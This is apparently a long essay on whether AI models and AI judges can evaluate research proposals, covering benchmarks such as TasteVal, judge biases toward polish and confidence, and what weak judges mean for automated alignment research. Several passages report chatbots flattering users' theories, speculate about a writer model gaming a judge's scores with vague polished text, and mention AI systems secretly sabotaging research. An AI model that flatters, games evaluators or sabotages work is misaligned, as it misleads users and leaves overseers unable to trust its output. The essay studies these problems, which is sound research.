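Models seem to do best when they can see results as they go. In TasteVal, published in October 2026, Sherburn and a co-author gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. At least two experts tried each problem. The model or expert described an experiment, the same coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of computing on one chip.

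The main score is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert on a problem needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches the same result in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems, but it lies entirely above 1.

Opus 5.5 has no TASTE score, but its predecessor, Opus 5, has scores on both TASTE and TasteVal. On the four TasteVal problems that have a separate figure, Opus 5 was roughly level with the best expert, with a multiplier of 1.12. On TASTE, its choices matched 51% of the researchers' preferences.

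These results are compatible because feedback can make up for poor prediction. Suppose a researcher can't predict which of many experiments will work but can try ten and keep the one with the best measured score. If the measurement is reliable, the one they keep will on average be better than 91% of the alternatives (10/11), compared with half for a single blind choice. TasteVal penalizes wasted experiments, so blind search wouldn't do well there, but a model can still recover from a bad choice within hours, while on TASTE it chooses once and never learns what would have happened.

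To see how much the feedback mattered, Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop is roughly what one would expect if the higher multiplier depended largely on having a clear score.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers searched records of AI agents at work for points where two attempts had gone in different directions and one had turned out better. They gave 14 models the record up to that point and asked which direction to take. A model had to choose correctly with the two options shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was already visible, and 21% when the deciding evidence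 came only after substantial further work. Extra reasoning made almost no difference, although it seemed to help Opus 5 on TasteVal. This suggests that reasoning is more useful when there are results to reason about.

TasteVal also supplies the problem and a single number to improve, so the model never has to decide what is worth working on. It rewards a different kind of idea than TASTE does. A model sorted 540 of the final submissions by originality and classed all of them as tuning, combining or modifying known methods, with no component that was new to the literature. Such changes are often enough to raise a benchmark score, but on TASTE, novelty was the quality that best predicted the researchers' preferences.

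Even with feedback, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was larger than the variation between identical runs. The strongest human experts measured that variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than it. In TasteVal, a held-out test score eventually exposes the mistake of trusting such improvements. The mistake would matter more in alignment research, where a study of whether a model is deceptive may have no such score.

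### What the field did next

The last kind of outcome is the direction that other researchers took. *IdeaTaste* uses this standard. Its agents could read nothing later than 2025, and their proposals were scored by how much they overlapped with papers from 2026. Because two groups working on the same topic wouldn't produce identical papers, the benchmark also measures how much the 2026 papers overlap with each other. The agents' overlap was 26% of this human level for citations and 18% for ideas.

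Experts who reviewed the 2026 papers and the agents' proposals blind mostly did not think the agents had found good ideas that people overlooked, which could otherwise have explained a low score. On a scale of 0 to 100, they put expected success at 71 for the papers, 54 for proposals that matched a paper, and 47 for proposals that matched nothing.

Matching is still a bad way to choose between models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings, 23 overall against an average of 39 for all six models. This may be because general ideas overlap with more papers than specific ones do. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, matching would reward some of the vagueness that a judge of proposals should catch.

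An informal experiment from July 2026 applied a similar method to alignment. Seven models received only the main finding from each of four recent alignment papers and proposed follow-up experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models between them recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. The other five involved a training technique that no model connected with the main finding. Newer models had no clear advantage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers.

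The creators had also reported that two of the models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, had memorised one of the papers. A reader objected that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before that paper. The creators accepted that they had the dates wrong and that their check had relied on the models' own reports that they recognised the text. The reader didn't think this invalidated the main results, and was more concerned about the small number of papers and samples. A deeper problem is that a paper contains only the experiments its authors ran, so a model that proposes a better experiment gets no credit.

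A larger version for alignment is feasible, but its labels would reflect the field's priorities. If Soares is right that most alignment research avoids the central difficulty, a model could also score well by avoiding it.

### Does taste carry over?

Developers can cheaply train a judge on questions with recorded outcomes, but they would have to hope that its skill carries over to alignment questions without such records.

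Some evidence suggests that it might. Tong and colleagues trained a version of their judge only on computer science papers and tested it on other subjects. It kept roughly a third to a half of the improvement that training on all subjects had produced. Pan and colleagues gave a teacher model the direction that had worked, had it explain the choice, and then trained a student model on the explanations. The student chose better on tasks it hadn't seen and completed more of a held-out set of programming tasks, although those programming tasks came from the same benchmark as many of the study's decision points.

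Gong and colleagues got a much weaker result. Their models trained on management research averaged only 32% to 38% in the seven other social sciences, while models trained on the field being tested averaged 58% to 65%. General-purpose models without this training scored about 32%. The largest management-trained model transferred best, so a frontier-sized judge might do better, but going from benchmark scores to the motives of future AI systems is surely a bigger jump than going from management to sociology.

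All of the evidence on both sides comes from tasks with recorded outcomes. It shows that a judge can sometimes learn more than patterns specific to one dataset, but not that it can learn without recorded outcomes. According to Bowkis and colleagues, generalisation from easier training tasks to ones that people can't readily check is an open problem. The comparison between Opus 5's two scores suggests they are right to worry, although TASTE's labels are noisy and its proposals had already been heavily screened.

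A more hopeful view is that the transition will be gradual enough for people to notice problems and correct them. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Claude models took over a growing share of the research at Anthropic during 2025, and reports that every model since Sonnet 3.7 has passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. The essay also concedes that fuzzy tasks such as research taste could become the bottleneck. The interview is weak evidence here, because its graders are again relying on their opinion of untested ideas.

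The question could be tested better than it has been. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research too recent to be in a model's training data, since it includes hard judgements whose answers people now know. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers have also produced many attempts at fixing alignment failures, each with a measured result. Someone could train a model to predict which of those attempts worked, then test it on recent alignment projects whose value became clear only after long and ambiguous experiments. If it did better than the same model without that training, this would be the first direct evidence that taste learned from quick, checkable results helps with slower, less certain alignment research.

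## Why judge models reward fluent but empty text

When a judge model's scores barely follow quality, other factors are influencing them. On TASTE, the order of the proposals and the research questions shown with them explained a little of this influence. Other studies point to four further factors: the surface of the text, whether a model wrote it, what the person asking seems to want, and the judge's failure to recognise old ideas. These need different remedies. For instance, hiding who submitted a proposal doesn't stop a judge from favouring confident wording.

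Most of these studies either changed a text's wording while trying to keep its content, or compared human and model verdicts on the same text. They show how much good wording can improve a judge's verdict, which is relevant here because a vacuous proposal has little besides its wording to be judged on. None of them gave judges proposals that experts had labelled vacuous.

### Length, polish and confidence

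*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports that four judge models preferred the longer of two article summaries in about 74% of the pairs that produced a clear verdict, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. This preference may be reasonable, since a longer summary may cover more, and people tend to prefer longer summaries too.

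In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated length from quality by assembling answers from a bank of true and false statements. Every answer had the same number of statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. Some answers also had clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. When two answers were equally good, GPT-4o-mini always chose the one with these clauses over the one without them, and the one with headings and bullet points over plain text. But it marked down obvious filler, so it favored the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

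Stronger models did much better. Each of 15 judges compared answers within sets of 30, exactly five of which were entirely correct. Counting wins recovered only half of the correct answers with Llama-3.1-8B and 56% with GPT-4o-mini, but all of them with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 judged just one set, and the task was factual. A model that can identify the true statements doesn't need to rely on how they sound, but it might when judging a research proposal, because quality is much harder to see there.

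Other measurements of length bias disagree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on a standard set of chat questions, but warns against assuming this holds elsewhere. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred padded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. A laboratory would therefore have to test its own judge on the kind of text it wants to evaluate.

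Confident wording also affects newer models. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more hedged version of each of 504 conference submissions, with instructions not to change the claims or evidence. Six models then reviewed each version separately, and all six favoured the more confident one.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the hedged version |
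|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15% | 10% |

(The other three were open models, which favoured the confident version by about three to six times.)

The judge models seem to penalize hedging more than they reward confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them.

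Some penalty for hedging may be fair, since hedging can remove a claim's content, and the hedged rewrites scored lowest on an automatic check of whether they kept the original's content. But the penalty is a poor way to catch vacuous proposals, which are often confident. It lowers the score of an author who admits that a method may fail on larger models, but not of one who promises to address hidden influences "at their source".

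The evidence that judge models reward technical vocabulary is weaker. Kousha and Thelwall, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found that in many fields ChatGPT's ratings of research correlated more strongly with the text's complexity and length than experts' ratings did. This correlation doesn't show that vocabulary raised the ratings, because complex papers differ from simple ones in other ways too.

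### Plans written by models

*AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues) tested whether judge models favour text by other models. For each of eight research projects, a researcher working on the topic and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two newer models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without being told who had written them.

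The model judges clearly favoured the model-written plans. Human reviewers gave model-written plans an average of 3.51 and human-written plans 3.52, while Opus 4.8 gave them 4.47 and 3.59, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The table shows the model-written plans' lead on each quality, calculated from the published averages.

| Quality | Human reviewers | Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
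| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Methods suited to the goal | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Planning of tools and resources | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

The model judges' preference was strongest for structure and lists of resources, which a writer can supply without knowing whether the project will work. It was about half as strong for methods, where the human reviewers slightly preferred the plans written by people.

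The judges didn't favour their own company's model. Of the three models, both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest marks and Claude's the lowest, while the human reviewers liked ChatGPT's plans least.

It isn't clear whether the judges were reacting to the style or to the fact that a model had written the plan. Both correctly identified the kind of author for all 32 plans, so they could have been reacting to either. A version of ChatGPT that scored the plans before identifying their authors showed the same gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recognised only 67% of the model-written plans, had a gap about half as large, but that fits both explanations.

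The human scores are also an unreliable standard. The four reviewers often disagreed and weren't necessarily specialists in the topics. Some of the researchers' plans were thin. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but scored one of the other human plans very low. Liu and colleagues therefore show that models and people disagree about model-written plans, but only suggest that the models are wrong.

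A judge model's general preference for model-written text would matter most where people and models compete for the same funding. It would matter less to a laboratory choosing among 80 drafts by one model, because every draft would get the same advantage. The laboratory's problem is that the judge can give too many drafts the top score. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave every plan by ChatGPT and DeepSeek 5 out of 5 for structure, so that score couldn't help anyone choose between them.

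Studies of full papers suggest the same, with caveats. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), human annotators judged the 15 pairs in which model reviewers had most strongly favoured a model-written paper over a human one. The annotators preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the model's in 33%. But selecting these pairs also selected for cases where the model reviewers were most likely to be wrong, so humans would probably disagree with them less on ordinary pairs.

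*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared real conference reviews. Reviewers who had used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The larger increase isn't necessarily favouritism, because model-assisted papers got lower scores in general and model-assisted reviews gave more middling ones. Reviews that pull every score towards the middle will raise weak papers most, whether or not a model helped write them.

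### Old ideas in new words

A proposal can also look better than it is because its idea came from someone else. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 model-written research proposals and papers and told them to presume copying and search for the source. The source papers' authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 (24%) matched an earlier method step by step or took a large part of it without credit. The experts gave six more the same ratings, but these were not confirmed. Including them would bring the total to 36%.

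One case was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which Si and colleagues had published as an example from their 2024 study. It described the same method as an existing paper in different terms, calling the paper's weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how similar each pair of answers is) a "resonance graph". The study's expert reviewers hadn't noticed the overlap, probably because their job was to rate the idea and not to look for its source.

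The experts' instructions could have made them too suspicious. In four cases the source authors lowered the rating by two points or more, and the confirmed figures account for this. Nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way, so the study doesn't show that models borrow more than people do.

To test automatic checks for copying, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 real papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying about 89% of the time when given a proposal together with its source. They caught 69% and 51%, respectively, when they had to search for the source, and 33% and 1% from memory alone. Newer models are surely better at searching, but the results show that finding the right paper was harder than comparing the two texts.

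A judge that mistakes unfamiliar words for a new idea will overrate vacuous proposals, as well as borrowed ones, which have substance but aren't new. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that model reviewers also approved fabricated papers.

*We are in the era of Science Slop* describes a case that involves two of these problems. Gemini 3.0 rated a model-written paper a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict as soon as the essay's author pointed out earlier work. The correction may have given the model information it lacked, or the model may simply have deferred to the user.

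### Theories that a chatbot had praised

A model can flatter someone when it can tell whose idea it is judging. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an essay for LessWrong newcomers, gives the usual explanation. Developers first train a model to predict text, which makes it good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. They then train it on people's ratings of its replies, and people tend to rate replies they like more highly. The resulting chatbot can work out what a particular user hopes to hear and say it. It responds enthusiastically to someone who writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery, whether or not the discovery is real.

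This explanation is plausible but not based on measurement. It can't explain much of the poor judgement on TASTE and SoundnessBench, where no author was waiting for an answer. Flattery is probably an extra problem when authors ask about their own work.

The consequences have appeared on LessWrong, where the moderator Raemon reported in July 2025, in *Raemon's Shortform*, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted closer to eight a day, up from less than one. One reader asked several chatbots where to post such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

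Some of these users proposed new frameworks for AI alignment. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* for June 2025 includes one that moderators rejected as "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* describes the same problem on a pro-AI forum, where moderators were banning people convinced they had made some incredible discovery, and blamed chatbots for flattering them.

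About eight months after the first post, Raemon described seeing fewer awakened chatbots and more reports of machine-learning experiments, such as removing parts of a model to see what happened. These reports sounded plausible at a glance but "usually don't explain the specific mechanism" that would make the experiment interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate work. Judging these reports is much closer to judging proposals, because the authors had apparently done some work but left out the reason for doing it.

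LessWrong doesn't let first-time writers include any model-written text. Since March 2026, established users have had to put such text in labelled blocks, and LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on a detector. Applying these rules takes moderators much less work than evaluating a theory, but the rules filter by authorship, so they would block a good idea written up by a model and allow an empty one written by a person.

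*So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* advises authors to write without a model and show their ideas to people. It warns that a model will call almost anything coherent "good", and that asking it to be brutally honest only makes it attack everything. The severe prompt on SoundnessBench had much the same effect.

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) is more willing to use models as critics, under certain conditions. The post advises anyone with a supposed breakthrough to show it to a different model with no memory of earlier conversations, without saying whose work it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. It advises against showing the criticism to the original chatbot, which may explain it away. The next step is to state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, record the prediction publicly and run the experiment.

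A reader objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis. In reply, eggsyntax mostly agreed but worried that people who had been misled would seize on any exception. That worry seems right for this audience, whose theories often make no definite claim.

These cases don't show how often chatbots praise empty ideas, because moderators never hear from people whose chatbots talked them out of posting.

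### What selection does to a weak judge

A judge's tastes matter more when someone generates many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each draft has a quality *Q* and a polish *P*, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is

*S* = 0.2*Q* + 0.98*P*.

The score then has a correlation of 0.2 with quality. (The weight on polish is √(1 − 0.2²) so that the score also has a standard deviation of 1.) Such a judge would pick the better of two random drafts 56% of the time, by the formula used earlier for screened proposals. This is within the range of the models' results on TASTE.

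The highest of 100 scores is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft therefore gains

- 0.2 × 2.51 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations in quality
- 0.98 × 2.51 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations in polish.

Selecting drafts with a perfect judge would have raised quality by 2.5. The draft the weak judge picks is better than a random draft about 64% of the time, but more polished about 99% of the time.

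This calculation assumes that quality and polish are unrelated and follow normal distributions, that the drafts are independent, and that the judge responds to nothing else. If part of the score were random noise instead of polish, the winning draft would be less polished but no higher in quality. Drafts by one model also tend to resemble each other, so 100 of them would probably produce smaller gains than calculated.

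The weak judge is still useful because it raises the quality of the selected drafts by half a standard deviation, and model judgements are inexpensive. But its main effect is to make those drafts look alike, which leaves a human reviewer with less information for telling them apart.

The problem is worse if vacuous drafts tend to read well. Suppose 10 of the 100 drafts are vacuous, and they score one standard deviation higher on average than the rest because they have no awkward details to explain. The highest-scoring draft would then be vacuous slightly more than half the time. The one-standard-deviation advantage is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for proposals, but the example shows that a modest difference in average scores can have a large effect on which draft is chosen.

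Asking the judge more often doesn't fix this, for a reason that Xu and colleagues prove. In their model, leaving aside the effect of order, how strongly a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on

*θₐ* − *θ_b* + *c*(*xₐ* − *x_b*),

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and *c* is the strength of the judge's bias. Now add some number to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same number from *c*. The formula gives exactly the same predictions as before. The judge's verdicts therefore can't reveal whether it is biased towards elaborate answers or whether those answers really are better. In their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons provided no information at all on this point.

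Showing a judge the same content in a plain and a polished style isolates its bias, because the quality of the content is the same in both. Laboratories could have judges score both versions of each proposal and distrust any judge that often gives them different marks. It would be hard, though, to polish a proposal without making it more specific.

### Training a writer on the judge's scores

Someone who picks from 100 drafts can do no better than the best of them and no worse than the worst. Training removes that limit. The writing model produces a batch of proposals, the judge scores them, and training makes whatever the high-scoring ones had in common more likely in later proposals. The process then repeats, with each batch starting from a higher level than the last.

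In the example above, a unit of polish raises the score 4.9 times as much as a unit of quality. A writer that could improve both equally easily would therefore gain about five units of polish for each unit of quality. In practice polish is surely easier to learn, so the gap would be larger.

The correlation of 0.2 may also not last, because it comes from ordinary drafts, and after enough training the writer will produce text unlike any of them. It could learn, for example, to make vague predictions instead of definite ones, because they give the judge less to criticise and the judge may fill in a sensible meaning, as human raters sometimes did with vague critiques. Further training would then lower the quality of the proposals while raising their scores.

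There is little direct evidence that judge models reward fluent but empty research proposals. The best indirect evidence is how chatbots behave. According to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, developers have trained them on approval from people and, more recently, from other models. When a question has no checkable answer, this training rewards whatever gets a thumbs-up. One version of ChatGPT became so agreeable that it agreed with a user who complained about its agreeableness. A person clicking a button is a weak judge, and the chatbot seems to have learned to please that person. But this explanation came after the fact, and nobody varied the judge to see whether the flattery changed.

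The near-perfect marks for structure in the physics study may have a similar origin, since both the writers and the judges were trained this way. They may also have picked up the same idea of good structure from the text they learned from. A better test would train a writer against a judge and have experts rate proposals from before, during and after training, without knowing which stage each came from. If the judge's marks rose and the experts' did not, the writer would have learned to make its proposals more polished but not more substantive.

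### Where models do better, and where people do no better

Judge models do respond to substance. GPT-5.4 almost never approved a plan whose datasets and measures came from the wrong field. In *Judging the Judges*, all five models usually distinguished a complete answer from one cut to 40% of its length, including the three that favored padding.

Judge models can be useful despite their biases, at least on finished papers, where their scores follow human decisions to some extent. The three models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones on average. Given one random accepted paper and one random rejected paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, even though it was the reviewer most affected by hedging in the table above.

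Models also differ a great deal in how effusively they praise papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of conference papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews (94%) by a Llama model, but the GPT model, at 16 of 50 (32%), was only slightly more effusive than the human reviewers, at 44 of 192 (23%).

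People can also mistake fluent nonsense for insight. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences made from randomly chosen buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating fell between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound", and participants who did better on reasoning tests tended to give lower ratings. Alignment researchers would presumably be even less impressed by sentences like that one, but buzzwords from their own field might fool them more easily.

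A commenter on Raemon's 2026 LessWrong post argued that the site should have AI grade posts for quality instead of trying to detect who wrote them. The comment included a shorter version of the argument, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which the commenter presented as better. Raemon replied that the model's version seemed "kinda contentless" compared with the original. The commenter reread it more carefully, agreed, and dropped the proposal for the time being. The text had been "good enough at first glance" that it was easy to forget to check it.

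## What weak judges would mean for automated alignment research

A judge that falls for polish matters most if a laboratory relies on it, and the leading plan for aligning very capable systems is to let AI agents do more and more of the research. As far as proposals are concerned, the hopeful argument runs roughly like this:

1. Models can write far more alignment proposals than people can, and some of them will be good.
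2. Judging a proposal is easier than producing one.
3. So models, or people working with them, can pick out the good ones.
4. So safety research can keep pace with research that makes AI systems more capable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) defends a cautious version of automated alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), AI labour that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but he now thinks that was the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so an MVP can't be harder to build. Once people had an MVP, it could help them align a superintelligence.

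He thinks the plan has "a real shot" but could fail in many ways, for example if nobody can evaluate the research well enough. That problem arises even when the AI systems aren't scheming. Systems that secretly sabotaged their own research would make every step harder.

### More proposals

Few people dispute that models can write proposals in bulk, but the results of *IdeaTaste* suggest that writing more of them may not produce many more good ideas. Reviewers in the study gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

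Bowkis and colleagues point out that people who have to review a large quantity of AI work may feel pressure to hurry, and then miss more mistakes.

The reply is that the average draft can be poor as long as someone can find the best ones. Drafts are easy to produce, and if only 5% of 1,000 are sound, that still leaves 50 sound plans. This seems right, but it depends entirely on the judge's ability to identify the sound plans.

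### Is judging really easier?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had argued that people couldn't verify alignment work done by an AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) called that claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher from whom Carlsmith takes the term "alignment MVP", also argues that verification is easier than generation in alignment research in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

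Christiano offered the point mostly without argument and said it wasn't part of his central hopes for alignment. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, which makes judging harder. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what works, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment.

John Wentworth (2023) makes the opposite case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, without knowing enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment to an AI would be in the client's position. They might misunderstand what it tells them, and they couldn't train a model to be a real expert because they couldn't tell one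 from a confident fake. They also wouldn't notice when the work had failed, so they couldn't improve it by trial and error.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a person asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and confirms that it is only predicting what text would usually follow the question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. He wants the people who delegate the work to learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial understanding would help.

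A reviewer of the post later replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still thinks delegation would work only for a cautious laboratory, because a reckless one would ask its AI for advice and then carry out whatever reckless plan it received.

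Wentworth's views haven't changed much. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI comes from their different views of how easy verification is. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it was worse than it needed to be in ways he had never noticed, and that manufacturers don't fix such faults because buyers can't see them. He gives Christiano's view of verification almost no chance of being right, though he still sees a real chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work. In *The Plan* (2025), he wrote that his own approach, which begins by clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, had not changed much. Christiano is not known to have revised his view either.

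The household example is less damaging than Wentworth suggests. As a commenter pointed out, a buyer with limited time can do well by choosing a decent product, even if a better one was possible. But while a refrigerator with hidden flaws still keeps food cold, a safety technique may be useless if its hidden flaw is in the part that was supposed to make it safe.

Judging a proposal can be easier than producing one without being accurate enough for the plan. Checking a proposal might take a tenth of the effort of writing it and still go wrong half the time. The best model scored 60% on the test by Baig and colleagues. That doesn't refute Christiano, because the test doesn't compare judging with writing, but it does count against the third step, at least if the judge is a model working alone.

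Another commenter on the 2024 post said that judging work can sometimes be harder than producing it, because people who produce work can stick to methods they understand, while judges have to assess whatever they are given.

Carlsmith thinks the effect of weak judges depends on the kind of research. Some work has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. Some is more like ordinary science, where people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. He thinks humanity has a good record of judging such work, but a much weaker record with "conceptual" research, where people can only think and argue. *Training AI to do alignment research* illustrates the difficulty with a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how quickly AI would take off. People following the debate were unsure who was right, and the worry is that AI-written research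 will leave its readers in the same position.

Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first, then use it to test better ways of judging conceptual research. This order is sensible, but proposals are hard to place in it. TASTE consists of proposals for experimental research, the kind he is most hopeful about. But experiments are easy to judge because they have results, and a proposal has none yet. Bowkis and colleagues include choosing research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Choosing an experiment may therefore be closer to conceptual work than running one is.

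Carlsmith also notes that people rarely judge research on the text alone. A reader who knows that a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer can trust the work more than the text would justify. Readers have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the text.

### What would be on the shortlist

Suppose a language model judge screens 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are sound. That proportion is hypothetical, but the approval rates used here are the averages that Ho and colleagues measured on SoundnessBench. With the standard prompt, the judge would approve 46 of the sound drafts and 703 of the 950 unsound ones, so about 6% of the approved drafts would be sound. With the severe prompt, it would approve 18 sound drafts and 189 unsound ones, raising the sound share to about 9%.

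By Bayes' rule, the judge's approval multiplies the odds that a draft is sound by the rate at which the judge approves sound drafts divided by the rate at which it approves unsound ones. The original odds are 1 to 19, so for half the shortlisted drafts to be sound, the judge must approve sound drafts at 19 times the rate of unsound ones.

| Judge | Sound approved | Unsound approved | Ratio | Share of shortlist that is sound |
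|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, standard prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Average model, severe prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, severe prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, severe prompt | 16.8% | 4.4% | 3.8 | 17% |
| Human experts, on 327 of the plans | 58% | 8% | 7.1 | 27% |
| A judge good enough for half | 50% | 2.6% | 19 | 50% |

The last judge would need a *d*′ (the measure of discrimination used earlier) of about 1.9, or about 3.0 to also keep 92% of the sound drafts. The highest *d*′ of any model on SoundnessBench was 1.33, for Opus 4.6 with the standard prompt.

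A weak judge can still produce a good shortlist if it is strict enough. In theory, a judge with a *d*′ of 1.33 could raise its threshold until it approved only about 12 of the 1,000 drafts, six of them sound. Losing the other 44 sound drafts might be acceptable, since more drafts are easy to generate. But the result is very sensitive to the judge's ability. With the *d*′ of 1.01 that Opus 4.6 had under the severe prompt, a shortlist in which half the drafts were sound would contain only about one sound draft. Both figures assume that the bell curves hold for the very highest scores, where polish is most likely to mislead a judge.

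Half is a demanding standard, since even the human experts would reach only 27%. If an expert then checked everything the average model had approved under the severe prompt, and the expert's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, about 40% of what remained would be sound, and ten of the original 50 would pass both checks.

Even a weak judge could therefore save people time. Rating each TASTE proposal took about 40 minutes of expert time. At that rate, reviewers would spend about 13 hours per sound proposal if they read every draft, but under eight if they read only the severe judge's shortlist. Letting the judge decide what to fund would be much worse, because about ten of every eleven proposals on its shortlist would be unsound.

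These figures could be too high or too low. SoundnessBench uses plans from papers that people submitted to a conference and leaves out borderline cases. Model-written drafts might have cruder faults that are easier to catch, or a style that the judge scores more highly. Newer models may also judge better than the ones in the table.

### More judges, critics and debates

The easiest fix is to use several judges and keep only the drafts they all approve. If their mistakes were independent, 14 average judges with the standard prompt would leave 15 sound drafts and 14 unsound ones. No single judge came near a shortlist that was half sound. But 14 copies of one model would mostly make the same mistakes. Models from different companies would do better, but their mistakes probably overlap too much for them to come close to this result.

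A model could instead act as a critic, listing a proposal's faults for a person or another model to check. That should help when the judge misses a fault that it would identify as one if it were pointed out. It won't help when the judge detects the fault and approves the plan anyway, as GPT-5.4 did with the speech plan. Thorne and colleagues also tried a council of simulated reviewers on grant applications, and it found no more of the planted defects than a single reading did.

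Paired discussion had mixed results for TASTE's researchers, and nobody has reported TASTE scores for models that discuss the proposals first.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One model defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacker picks the step that looks weakest, the defender breaks it into smaller steps, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a human judge to settle. A deductive argument fails if any step fails, so the judge never has to check all of it.

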